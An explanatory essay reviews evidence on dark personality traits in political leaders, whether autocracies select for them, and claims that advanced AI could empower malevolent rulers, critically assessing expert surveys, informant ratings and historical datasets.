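# Malevolent Personality Traits in Leaders, Regime Type and Advanced AI

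## What are malevolent traits, and what is claimed about leaders who have them?

Malevolent traits are lasting features of personality that make a person more willing to harm others or less troubled when others are harmed. Psychologists usually call them dark or socially aversive traits. The best known are narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. Since 2020, a small group of writers on long-term risk has argued that these traits matter far more in rulers than in anyone else. They claim that autocracies tend to put people with these traits in power and keep them there, and that advanced artificial intelligence would make such rulers much more dangerous.

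Althaus and Baumann (2020) combined the parts of this argument in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They wrote for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them care especially about how the next centuries will turn out, not just the next decades.

### The four traits

Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy make up what psychologists call the dark triad. With sadism added, they speak of the dark tetrad.

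A narcissistic person has an inflated sense of their own importance, needs a great deal of admiration and feels entitled to special treatment. In ordinary life, such a person might lie about their achievements to win admiration now, even though they will lose it when the lie is exposed. Among rulers, the clearest sign of narcissism is a personality cult. Althaus and Baumann point out that Hitler, Stalin, Mao and most other dictators put enormous resources into theirs.

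Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, usually combined with a low opinion of people in general. For example, a colleague who secretly keeps a record of other people's mistakes in case it becomes useful is behaving in a Machiavellian way.

Psychopathy combines callousness (little guilt or sympathy) with boldness and often with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. A psychopathic person may understand other people's feelings well and make use of them without sharing them. Althaus and Baumann have in mind conduct such as Stalin's habit of turning on former comrades and friends.

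Sadism means enjoying others' suffering, or wanting it for its own sake. It is distinct from sexual sadism, a clinical disorder. Althaus and Baumann cite Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that Hitler had the film of the 1944 plotters' executions shown over and over. They also admit that judging the personality of people long dead is uncertain.

### The dark factor

People who score high on one of these traits typically score high on the others too, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*. In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) attribute this pattern to a common core, which they named the dark factor of personality, or D, in 2018. They define D as a general tendency to pursue one's own advantage while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together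 with beliefs that justify doing so.

D is modelled on general intelligence. People who do well at number puzzles tend to do well on vocabulary tests, and psychologists explain this by a general ability that helps with both. Similarly, D is a general tendency that underlies the dark traits, and each trait expresses it differently. A psychopathic person may hardly notice the harm they do, a Machiavellian person notices but does not care, and a sadist enjoys the harm itself. "Advantage" in the definition includes pleasure and feelings of superiority as well as money and status, so the definition can cover a sadist who gains nothing else.

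The evidence for D is fairly good by the standards of personality research. In earlier studies, the same psychologists looked at nine dark traits and found that one shared factor fitted people's answers. A person's D score predicted their separate dark traits four years later, often about as well as their earlier scores on those traits did. Adding the separate traits to D seldom improved predictions of behaviour. For the 2019 paper, the psychologists used answers from over 165,000 people to cut a pool of more than 180 statements down to questionnaires of 70, 35 and 16 items. They then compared people's scores with their behaviour, including in a test where participants could cheat to get out of a tedious task.

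D mostly leaves out the outgoing self-assurance of many narcissists and the recklessness of many psychopaths, so a person can stand out far more on narcissism or psychopathy than on D.

The justifying beliefs in the definition matter a good deal for politics. They can be a sense of entitlement, a view of the world as a competitive jungle, or the thought that stupid people deserve what they get, so someone high in D need not think of themselves as wicked. *What is malevolence?* (2024), an essay that follows up on Althaus and Baumann's work, gives Stalin as an example. It concludes that his communist convictions were at least partly real because he risked prison and exile for them when revolution looked far from certain, which would make sincerity poor evidence of good character.

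### Matters of degree, and the trouble with self-control

All of these traits come in degrees. Clinicians separate psychopaths from everyone else by a more or less arbitrary cutoff score, which sometimes differs between countries. Most people sometimes flatter a superior or enjoy a rival's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with people at the far end of the scale, who would enjoy watching torture or would kill former friends just to make their own position safer. In this sense, a malevolent leader is one with clearly elevated dark traits, which is a judgement of degree rather than a diagnosis.

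The mix of traits also matters. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most widely used measures of psychopathy, has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. People who score high on the second group are more likely to end up in prison, in psychiatric wards or homeless, which makes it harder for them to take over a country. A callous person with good self-control can wait, keep promises for as long as they are useful, and appear selfless. Althaus and Baumann think, plausibly, that this person is probably the more dangerous of the two.

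This claim is also hard to prove, because researchers have mostly studied psychopathy in prisoners and know least about the people who most worry Althaus and Baumann. One mildly comforting finding is that callousness and impulsiveness tend to go together, so many people who would do terrible things with power lack the discipline to get it. *What is malevolence?* leaves open how many people are callous without being impulsive.

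### How common are such people?

The same essay collects three kinds of figure, and they cannot all bear the same weight.

It estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder, the diagnostic categories, each affect at least about 2% of the general population. Published estimates vary widely. A meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), which pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults in Western countries, put psychopathy at 4.5% across all instruments but at 1.2% with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which critics say relies too heavily on criminal behaviour. Trull and colleagues (2010) found narcissistic personality disorder in 6.2% of 43,093 American adults when at least one symptom had to cause social or occupational trouble. Counting only symptoms that caused distress or impairment lowers the rate in the same survey to 1.0%. Winsper and colleagues (2020) used that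 stricter figure in a worldwide meta-analysis and estimated a rate of 1.9%.

The choice of definition therefore changes the estimated prevalence by a factor of about four for psychopathy and about six for narcissism. "At least 2%" is a fair summary of the middle of this range, though the strictest measures give lower figures. These figures can't be used to estimate how many rulers have such traits, because rulers aren't chosen at random and people whose traits reach a clinical threshold are less likely than others to get or keep high office.

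The second figure comes from DarkFactor.org, where anyone can fill in the D questionnaire. About 3% of those who do so have an average score of 4 or more, on a scale where 5 is the darkest possible answer. In the essay's judgement, such answers would be worrying in anyone with real influence over advanced AI. More than two million people have taken the test, but a large sample doesn't correct for the fact that they chose to take it. Moshagen and colleagues attracted their website samples through media coverage, and the volunteers received nothing except their score. People who are curious about their own dark side may well score differently from the public, so 3% could be too high or too low for the population as a whole.

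Among more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, 16.7% agreed or strongly agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024) used the same dataset in *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* to study how dark traits relate to political views.

This result does not show that one person in six is a sadist. Respondents might have taken "some people" to mean a single person who once did them a terrible wrong, and some may not have taken talk of hell literally. According to the essay, perhaps 4% were not sincere, though more people probably hid such wishes than invented them. The statement comes from a scale for "Frustralia", its creator's term for amoralism caused by frustration, so agreement may reflect bitterness as much as pleasure in pain. The percentages are also unweighted,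 meaning they were not adjusted to make each sample more representative of its country's population.

Other, less dramatic answers in the same dataset support the same conclusion. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked then received two, and about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. In a separate survey, Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, about 12% said in 2021 that they take revenge for a serious wrong. These answers make it likely that a wish to hurt particular people is fairly common, but they provide very little evidence about how many people would act on it if they ran a state.

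### Regimes, advanced AI and suffering risks

An autocracy is a regime whose rulers cannot lose office through free and fair elections. Autocracies differ in who can restrain the leader. In some, a party or an army keeps control of appointments and the security forces. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and anyone who might object owes their job to that person. An elected strongman wins office by election and then works to concentrate power, and may become an autocrat or lose the next election.

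Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the work rulers now need people for, including military and administrative work. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers willing to shoot and officials willing to work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the means by which people keep control of their institutions, including voting. People could lose control faster through an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy in Oxford, discussed this possibility with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation for people who want to do good. He considers such a coup plausible, given how often armies have seized power when they could get away with it.

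A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though a single event could be both. Malevolent rulers are relevant to s-risks because a sadist might want suffering, whereas most disasters produce it as a by-product. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds fanatics, who may believe that wrongdoers morally ought to suffer terribly. The worst case combines such a ruler with lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse.

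### The argument in five premises

Althaus and Baumann do not number their steps, and later writers have filled some of them in. The whole comes down to five claims:

1. People with strongly elevated dark traits seek power more than others do, and are often good at getting it.
2. Autocracies favour such people on the way to the top.
3. Once such a person rules, an autocracy has no reliable way to remove them.
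4. The ruler's character shapes what the state does, including how much cruelty it commits.
5. Advanced AI would remove the limits that remain, such as the ruler's need for willing helpers and perhaps even the ruler's death.

There is some empirical evidence for the claim about ambition, but it is indirect. *What is malevolence?* cites a study by Houston (2019) in which all four tetrad traits were associated with a stronger desire for power. It also cites a German survey of 1,526 adults, in which those higher in the self-admiring kind of narcissism were slightly more likely to supervise other people at work two years later. Both findings rely on self-reports, and the second concerns workplace supervision, which is quite different from running a police state.

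Evidence could settle whether autocracies select for dark traits, but so far the case rests mostly on examples and reasoning. The examples are leaders such as Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, who are remembered because of what they did. Althaus and Baumann note that historians may spot dark traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. The reasoning is that where rivals settle their contests by betrayal and murder, people who shrink from both will lose. That sounds like common sense, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is. Published ratings of actual leaders are a more direct test.

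The claim about removal could be checked against the record of how autocrats lose office, but neither essay does this. Althaus and Baumann give the claim little space. *What is malevolence?* concedes that little evidence bears directly on whether dark traits help people keep power, and relies instead on evidence about career success. One study it cites found a correlation of 0.22 between top managers' self-reported dark triad scores and how far their small and medium-sized firms had expanded abroad, which is very indirect evidence about whether such traits help a ruler survive a coup.

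Ideological fanaticism, meaning absolute certainty in a doctrine joined to hatred of outsiders and readiness for violence, is a serious rival to malevolent character as an explanation for the harm done under autocrats. Althaus and Baumann think they see a correlation between autocrats' malevolence and that harm, but they warn that it may not be causal. Their best comparison is among Soviet leaders, where Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, however, names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those under Stalin, Mao and Hitler, so the same three men are leading evidence for both explanations. Althaus and Baumann grant that such ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities. They reply that people with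 dark traits are drawn to violent doctrines and can then make them worse, which makes the two causes difficult to separate.

The claim about AI is conjecture, since no ruler has had such technology. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI of at least human ability and the means to live indefinitely as a computer emulation of his brain. They call specific scenarios of this kind necessarily speculative. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* adds that people willing to seize power using AI are more likely than others to have dark triad traits. Such a takeover would therefore favor people with these traits even in a country that had been a democracy.

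These writers all acknowledge that the support for their claims is thin. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent rulers to broader dangers, such as great-power war and the spread of extremism, "fairly weak", and are "only somewhat confident" in those links. *What is malevolence?* warns that its authors have not carefully vetted every study they cite. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the problem as "sometimes recommended", a step below the organisation's top priorities, and says it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others.

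The argument could still hold without some of its premises, however. *What is malevolence?* points out that even if the people in control of transformative AI were only about as malevolent as the general population, there would still be a real chance that one of them would use it malevolently. This weaker version doesn't require evidence that autocracies favour ruthless people, because such selection only raises a risk that is already worryingly high. The claim that a ruler's personality affects what the state does is harder to drop, because without that effect it would hardly matter who ruled.

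## Do autocrats score higher on dark traits than other leaders?

Experts rate elected strongmen clearly higher on dark traits than other politicians. It is much harder to say whether the same is true of rulers who never risk losing an election, because researchers have scored only a few of them, mostly notorious ones, and have rarely scored ordinary leaders the same way for comparison.

### Judging a leader from a distance

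Researchers have to judge a dictator's personality from what he has said and done, or from the accounts of people who know something about him, because dictators don't fill in personality questionnaires and would have good reason to lie if they did.

The oldest approach is biography. In a 1943 profile, the Office of Strategic Services, the American forerunner of the CIA, described Hitler as a "neurotic psychopath". Jerrold Post profiled foreign leaders for the CIA until 1986 and later published profiles of Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong-il, Muammar Gaddafi and others. According to *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, Post studied a leader's childhood, relationships and speeches, much as the psychoanalyst Walter Langer had done with Hitler. Such profiles can be detailed, but the psychologists Coolidge and Segal (2009), in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf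 Hitler?*, complain that they usually give one person's opinion and seldom use a standard test. Immelman (2003), in *The Personality Profile of North Korea's Kim Jong-Il*, worked more systematically by collecting media reports and scoring them with a diagnostic inventory, though such scores can only be as accurate as the reports.

Other researchers ask informants, people who knew the leader or have studied him closely, to fill out a standard questionnaire about him. Clinicians similarly ask a patient's relatives for their views. Coolidge and Segal cite a review of 17 informant studies of personality disorders, which found that informants tend to agree with one another and, at least modestly, with what people say about themselves.

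An expert survey extends this idea to many leaders at once. Scholars who follow a country's politics answer a few questions about each leading candidate, and the researchers average the answers. The survey has to be short because few academics would answer hundreds of questions about every candidate.

Researchers can measure narcissism from speeches, without human raters. Yang and colleagues (2018) counted first-person pronouns in the speeches of American presidents and Australian prime ministers and treated frequent use as a sign of narcissism. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A scoping review of research literature*, their survey of work on dark traits in politicians, that such indirect measures can be inaccurate. Politicians often read out what a speechwriter has written, and a ruler who always says "the Party" instead of "I" would score low even if he were narcissistic.

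### Deeds read back into character

Everyone who rates Stalin knows about the purges. A rater who calls him callous may be describing his personality, or may only be repeating that he had a great many people killed. Psychologists call it criterion contamination when knowledge of an outcome influences the measure that is supposed to explain it.

This is a serious problem for the argument about malevolent leaders, which treats character as a cause of cruelty. If raters infer leaders' character from their cruelty, the two will be correlated even if character doesn't cause cruelty, so the correlation isn't evidence that it does.

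*Dark Personalities in Power* (Carson, 2022), a master's thesis at Leiden University, assesses Stalin from his life history and the opinions of historians. Its methods include comparing a leader's behaviour in office with the typical behaviour of people with personality disorders. Carson then uses Stalin's traits to explain how Stalin came to power. Evidence from his years as dictator can't support that explanation because it comes after the outcome, though evidence from his youth could.

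The same doubt applies to larger samples. In 2004, Haviland and colleagues compared 42 past and present national leaders with a profile of psychopathy drawn up by experts. Smith and colleagues report that the 13 controversial leaders scored higher on average than the 29 respected ones (0.21 against −0.14). Controversial leaders may really be more psychopathic, but raters who think badly of people with bad reputations would produce the same result.

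Raters' political loyalties also affect the scores. When Nai and Maier asked American voters about Donald Trump's Machiavellianism, strong Democrats rated him 6.5 on average in one comparison, while strong Republicans rated him 3.8 on the same scale. Scholars may rate leaders more fairly than voters do, but their politics could still affect their scores.

### The survey of 157 candidates

The best test so far is Nai and Toros (2020), *The peculiar personality of strongmen*. They compared 14 leaders they classed as autocrats with 143 other candidates, drawn from 81 elections worldwide between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 scholars rated the leaders and candidates.

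In the week after each election, the survey team emailed experts who had worked on that country's elections or political communication. About 20% replied. An average of 6.3 experts rated each candidate, and Nai and Toros dropped any candidate with fewer than three raters. The experts scored each candidate from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high) on only two statements per dark trait, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive".

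The strongmen came out higher on all three traits of the dark triad. The survey did not cover sadism.

| Average rating (0–4) | 14 "autocrats" | 143 other candidates | 59 right-wing candidates among the 143 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce gaps as large as those between the first two columns. The experts also rated the strongmen as less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the other leaders, but about as conscientious and open to new experience.

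The last column compares the strongmen only with other right-wing candidates, because all 14 are on the right. The experts leaned slightly left on average, at 4.39 on a ten-point scale, and they gave right-wing candidates in general darker ratings. The narrower comparison shrinks the gaps by between a third and nearly a half. The gaps in psychopathy and narcissism remain statistically significant at the usual threshold, while the gap in Machiavellianism narrowly misses it. This comparison removes the effect of any prejudice against the right as a whole, but not of a dislike that grows stronger the further right a candidate stands. Nai and Toros think that critics should not overestimate ideological bias in such ratings.

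### How large is the gap?

Nai and Toros report an effect size of 0.67 for psychopathy. This is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations within the groups. The printed 0.67 is almost certainly too low.

A footnote in the article gives the formula. It multiplies the test statistic *t* by two and divides by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which are the number of candidates minus two:

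2 × 4.20 / √155 ≈ 0.67

This shortcut works for two groups of equal size. Here one group has 14 members and the other has 143, and the formula for unequal groups gives

4.20 × √(1/14 + 1/143) ≈ 1.2

Nai and Toros do not report the second result, which is calculated from the published numbers. The same correction raises narcissism from 0.58 to about 1.0 and Machiavellianism from 0.51 to about 0.9. In the comparison with right-wing candidates alone, it raises psychopathy from 0.60 to about 0.75.

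The article labels the 0.13 and 0.07 beside the two psychopathy averages as standard deviations, but they make sense only as standard errors, which measure how precisely each average is known. If they were standard deviations, the two groups would be almost twelve standard deviations apart, which is absurd. Converting the standard errors to standard deviations gives a *d* of about 1.1, close to the corrected figure.

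The experts saw a big difference between the strongmen and the other candidates, bigger than the article suggests, but the two groups still overlap a good deal. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, between 15 and 20 of the other 143 candidates were rated higher on psychopathy than the average strongman, which is more people than there are strongmen in the sample. The experts rated Emmanuel Macron above 3.5 on narcissism, higher than the strongmen's average.

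Narcissism had the highest average score of any trait across all 157 candidates. Rosenthal's *Narcissism and Leadership* quotes Post's remark that public life would lose a perilous number of people if everyone with marked narcissistic characteristics left. A dictator who scores far above the general public on narcissism may therefore score only a little above other politicians.

### Fourteen strongmen and no dictators

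The 14 are Andrej Babiš (Czech Republic), Jair Bolsonaro (Brazil), Rodrigo Duterte (Philippines), Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey), Nikola Gruevski (Macedonia), Benjamin Netanyahu (Israel), Narendra Modi (India), Viktor Orbán (Hungary), Vladimir Putin (Russia), Matteo Salvini (Italy), Serzh Sargsyan (Armenia), Heinz-Christian Strache (Austria), Donald Trump (United States) and Aleksandar Vučić (Serbia).

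Nai and Toros picked the 14 leaders because political and media observers often describe them as autocrats. They also say that these men lead electoral democracies, though this overstates how democratic Russia is. Most of the 14 could still lose power at the ballot box when the experts rated them, so "elected strongmen" is a better name than "autocrats". China, North Korea and Venezuela are absent because the survey covered only countries with competitive elections. The study therefore compares one kind of candidate with other candidates, and doesn't cover generals who seized power, party bosses or men who inherited a dictatorship from their fathers.

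Another problem is that the choice of the 14 probably accounts for part of the gap by itself. Nai and Toros describe the 14 as sharing a bellicose approach to politics, regular threats against opponents and frequent conflict with the media, and anyone who regularly threatens opponents will strike most people as callous. However, the experts did not have to say who was an autocrat, so they could not simply match a dark personality to that label.

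Other features of the list may have the opposite effect and narrow the gap. The grounds for inclusion vary widely. Nai and Toros mention extrajudicial killings in Duterte's case, but for Modi only a habit of projecting an image of himself as fearless, strong and masculine. They also leave out politicians such as Marine Le Pen and Geert Wilders, who had not won national power. The 14 people on the list and the 143 in the comparison group make up the full dataset of 157, so any such politicians in the dataset must be in the comparison group, where they would narrow the gap if the experts gave them dark ratings. The comparison group also contains many losing candidates, which may widen the gap, because an earlier study of the same survey found that candidates with higher psychopathy ratings tended to win more votes. The published averages don't show which of these effects is largest.

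The scores of individual leaders are less reliable than the averages. Experts agreed most about Trump, whom they gave the highest narcissism and Machiavellianism scores of the 14 leaders, and least about Salvini. The six ratings of Salvini had an average standard deviation of 1.27, which gives a margin of error of roughly one point either way on a scale whose ends are four points apart.

Nai and Toros also found that a single dimension, running from friendly, stable and conscientious to dark, accounted for 52.6% of the variation in ratings across the traits. Every strongman except Sargsyan fell towards the dark end. One would expect such a dimension if dark traits share a common core, as the psychologists who proposed D believe, but also if each rater formed one overall impression of a politician, good or bad, and let it colour every answer. Earlier research suggests that people do simplify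 public figures in this way, and two statements per trait are too few to separate the explanations.

Nai and Toros defend their method by noting that students and experts rated the same politicians similarly, and that the ratings often matched descriptions in the press. This shows that the ratings are consistent, but not that the raters had any information beyond what the press had reported.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao in their biographies

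The richest evidence on actual dictators is still biographical. Althaus and Baumann cite reports that Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. They also cite Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao for the claim that he enjoyed watching torture and imitated what the victims went through.

Some of these reports are better evidence of character than others. A ruler might order torture for strategic reasons, since a reputation for cruelty may deter plots. Private enjoyment is better evidence of sadism because it doesn't deter anyone. If Speer was right about Hitler and the execution film, deterrence can't explain the repeated showings. But few people see what a dictator enjoys in private, so the strongest evidence tends to come from a single memoir or biography.

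People who met these men often judged them very differently. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Truman believed Stalin would stand by his agreements. According to Coolidge and Segal, Carl Jung watched Hitler and Mussolini together in Berlin in the late 1930s and found Hitler frightening but saw warmth and energy in Mussolini. Althaus and Baumann, however, list Mussolini among dictators with clearly elevated dark traits.

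Althaus and Baumann conclude that many people fail to detect malevolence, especially when ideology or patriotism affects their judgement. They add that statesmen may have said such things for political reasons. But if experienced politicians could not see these traits when negotiating with the leaders, later readers may be confident that they see them largely because they know what happened next, which would weaken Althaus and Baumann's case. Both explanations could be true, since a manipulative leader would charm his contemporaries and look obviously malevolent in hindsight.

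The bigger weakness is the choice of cases. Althaus and Baumann name ten dictators with clear dark traits, from Hitler to Pol Pot. They also name five men who rose to power in fairly autocratic regimes and seemed more benevolent: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Neither list is a random sample, so they show that autocracies can produce both kinds of ruler, but not which kind is more common.

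### Informants on three dictators

Coolidge and Segal came closest to measuring dictators with a proper instrument. They used a 225-statement questionnaire that Coolidge had helped develop, in a version that informants fill in about someone else. It covers 14 personality disorders, including sadistic personality disorder, which American psychiatrists once listed in an appendix to their diagnostic manual but never made an official diagnosis. In an earlier study, five academic specialists completed it about Hitler. Eleven Iraqis who had known Saddam Hussein for a median of 24 years completed it about him. For Kim Jong-il, Coolidge and Segal had one informant, a South Korean psychiatrist who had published on the politics of both Koreas.

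The average person scores 50 on the questionnaire, and ten points is one standard deviation. On the sadistic scale, Kim scored 81.1, Saddam Hussein 81.0 and Hitler about 76. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in a thousand would reach 81. On the narcissistic scale, all three scored between 74 and 79, and their paranoid and antisocial scores were about as high. The three profiles were also similar. When the 14 scales are ranked by score for each man, the correlations between the rankings range from 0.76 to 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order.

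At face value, these results are extreme. The study of Saddam Hussein deserves the most weight because his informants had known him personally for decades and did not have to rely on news reports. They agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.57. But Coolidge and Segal describe them as former Iraqi nationals, and people who had left Saddam Hussein's Iraq may have had strong reasons to think the worst of him.

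The rating of Kim is much weaker. Coolidge and Segal acknowledge that they don't know how biased their single informant, a psychiatrist, was, and that items tested on Americans may not suit a North Korean. *Kim Jong-il* (2006), a paper on his strategy and psychology, reports that people who had met him disagreed about what he was like. It describes his popular image as a kind of cross between Saddam Hussein and Hitler. Three years later, Coolidge and Segal published a profile of Kim that closely resembled those of Hussein and Hitler. The psychiatrist may have rated Kim accurately, but a rater who knew only the popular image would have produced much the same profile.

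Coolidge and Segal's full table has 42 personality disorder scores, 14 for each man, and none is below the average of 50. Saddam Hussein's informants rated him well above average even on dependent and self-defeating traits, which hardly fit the usual picture of a tyrant. He may have had many problems at once, but scores raised across the board also suggest that the informants, who had plenty of reason to condemn him, ticked "yes" to almost anything bad.

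High scores on this questionnaire are not unique to dictators either. Smith and colleagues report that when Fiala and colleagues (2020) gave a shorter version to American voters, Trump's own supporters placed him in the 98th percentile for sadistic traits and the 94th for narcissistic ones. Those ratings show how readily distant observers give a polarising politician extreme scores, but can't establish what Trump is like. To learn whether dictators stand out, Coolidge and Segal would have needed the same kinds of informants to rate some democratic leaders and little-known autocrats as well.

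### Ludwig's count of the century's rulers

C-SPAN's *King of the Mountain* (2002) is an interview with Arnold Ludwig, a psychiatrist at the University of Kentucky, about his book of the same title. Over 18 years, Ludwig collected information on all 1,941 people who ruled a recognised country in the twentieth century and read more than 1,200 biographies. He then studied in greater depth 377 rulers about whom more was known.

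Ludwig sorted these rulers into six types: monarchs, tyrants, visionaries, authoritarians, transitional leaders and democrats. He found that 74% of dictators were involved in some kind of war, including civil rebellions, while in office, compared with 37% of democratic leaders.

That difference is evidence about behaviour rather than character. Dictators often stay in office longer, which gives them more years in which to have a war. They also leave their opponents fewer ways to remove them short of rebellion, and a rebellion counts towards the 74%. A mild-mannered dictator could therefore be counted in that group without wanting to fight anyone.

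Ludwig told C-SPAN that a tyrant rules mainly for power and perks, usually through the military and oppression, and gave "Papa Doc" Duvalier of Haiti and Saddam Hussein as examples. A study that found tyrants more selfish than democrats would partly be repeating this definition. Ludwig put Stalin and Mao in a separate category, visionaries, whose apparent aim is to transform their country. Althaus and Baumann, drawing on much of the same history, use both men as central examples of malevolent character. The disagreement is another sign that character is hard to separate from ideology.

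### A small and lopsided field

Smith and colleagues searched for English-language studies of dark traits in real politicians, published between 2002 and 2025, and found only 40. Half dealt with the United States alone. Nearly half reported findings about Donald Trump, and more than three quarters appeared after his election in 2016. In 80% of the 40 studies, some or all of the ratings came from outside observers. Fifteen drew on just two datasets: the election survey that Nai and Toros used, and a set of expert ratings of American presidents.

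Only three of the 40 studies concentrate on dictators who ruled without competitive elections. All three are by Coolidge, Segal and their colleagues, and they cover the same three rulers. The latest paper reuses the earlier profiles, so the three studies count as one line of research.

One reason is that scholars living under a dictator can't safely fill in a questionnaire about whether he is callous. Another is the Goldwater Rule, an American Psychiatric Association ethics rule that bars members from commenting publicly on a person's mental health unless they have examined the person and have consent. The association introduced it after psychiatrists publicly declared the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater unfit in 1964. Smith and colleagues suggest that the rule may have discouraged clinical profiles in general, although some interpret it as covering only statements about living people.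 Intelligence agencies have probably continued to write such profiles, but they rarely publish them.

These obstacles do not prevent research on dead leaders. Historians could take a random sample of Ludwig's 1,941 rulers, including both autocrats and democrats, and remove from each biography all names and everything that happened after the person took power. Raters could then score the edited biographies without being told whom they described. The study would be laborious, and some rulers would be easy to recognise, but it would address both contaminated ratings and hand-picked cases.

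## Do autocracies pick ruthless people, or does power make them so?

If autocrats do have darker personalities than other leaders, one explanation is that ruthless people may be more likely to reach the top of an autocracy. Another is that ordinary people may become ruthless once they are there. Keeping a fairly small number of dangerous people away from power would help a great deal if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, anyone who gains that power could become dangerous.

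### What it takes to reach the top

Autocrats reach office in very different ways, and only some of these favour a person who is willing to betray or kill.

The ancient Athenians filled most public offices by drawing lots. Under that system, people with strongly elevated dark traits should win office roughly in proportion to their share of the population, provided they put their names forward as often as everyone else.

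Inheritance under a fixed rule selects rulers almost at random, because nobody can compete to be born a king's eldest child. But heirs are not a random sample of the population. Althaus and Baumann cite research indicating that genes influence dark traits, so a man who murdered rivals to gain the throne may pass on some of his character. And if a ruler picks his favourite son, or the sons fight for the throne, the succession is still a contest. Althaus and Baumann's list of malevolent dictators includes both Kim Il-sung, who founded North Korea's ruling dynasty, and Kim Jong-il, who inherited it. One father and son are very weak evidence of genetic influence, particularly since the son also grew up at his father's court.

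An official in a ruling party usually has to please superiors and collect allies for decades as he rises. This should weed out people who can't control their tempers, but it might suit a patient manipulator well. It also gives his colleagues decades to find out what he is like. Whether that helps keep ruthless people out depends on what the colleagues want. Those who fear a purge will look for someone mild, while a faction in a power struggle may prefer someone who frightens its rivals.

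Coups are usually less violent than they sound. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, points out that coup leaders rarely fight for long, and that officers try to avoid a battle that could damage the army or start a civil war. A plotter may never have to kill anyone, though he needs troops, secrecy and the nerve to risk execution.

Revolutions demand far more of their leaders. Most revolutions fail, because even a weak state usually has more resources than its opponents. Those who win often have to defeat rivals and counterrevolutionaries afterwards. A cautious person is therefore unlikely to start a revolution. Building on 2013 work by the political scientist Jeff Colgan, Kim argues that revolutions select for people who are ideologically committed, tolerant of risk and experienced in using violence successfully.

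Callousness and sadism are not on that list, though they may accompany the traits that are. Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link psychopathy to extreme risk-taking. But people also risk their lives out of courage or religious faith, so a taste for risk is weak evidence of a dark personality.

### How revolutionary leaders behave in office

*Measuring Revolution* (Colgan, 2012) presents a dataset of revolutionary governments and leaders from 1945 to 2004. To count as revolutionary, a leader had to come to power through armed force or mass protest and then make dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, the place of religion and the official ideology. These leaders tended to be younger than other leaders and more prone to international conflict.

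Kim used the dataset to study when governments begin mass killings of their own civilians. His sample covers 162 countries from 1955 to 2004, and he counts each year in each country as one observation. Mass killings began about 2 times per 100 country-years under revolutionary leaders, 0.8 times under other leaders who took power irregularly, and 0.3 times under leaders who entered office by the normal procedure. Eighteen of the 41 mass killings began under revolutionary leaders, who account for only 13% of the country-years. (That is 44% of the killings, though the article prints 41%.)

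Revolutions tend to happen in poor, unstable countries at war, where mass killing is more likely whoever rules. Kim therefore adjusted for civil and international war, income, political instability, ethnic divisions and how democratic the regime was. The adjusted risk was still higher under revolutionary leaders, at 1.3% a year compared with 0.3% under the others. Among leaders who had taken power irregularly, the revolutionaries were still about three times as likely as the rest to start a mass killing.

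This fits the idea that violent contests select dangerous people, but the result for coup leaders and other irregular entrants fits it less well. If a willingness to break the rules and use force were enough to identify dangerous people, this group should also be clearly more dangerous than leaders who entered normally. After the adjustments, Kim found no significant difference. But his estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from less than half the normal risk to almost four times as much, so coup leaders could be considerably more dangerous without Kim detecting it.

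Factors other than dark traits could also explain the figures for revolutionaries. The higher risk was statistically clear only for revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology, one that justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people. Revolutionaries also bring loyal, disciplined organisations with them, which matters because a leader can't carry out a mass killing if his soldiers refuse. Kim says he can't tell how much of the effect comes from the leaders' characteristics and how much from these organisations.

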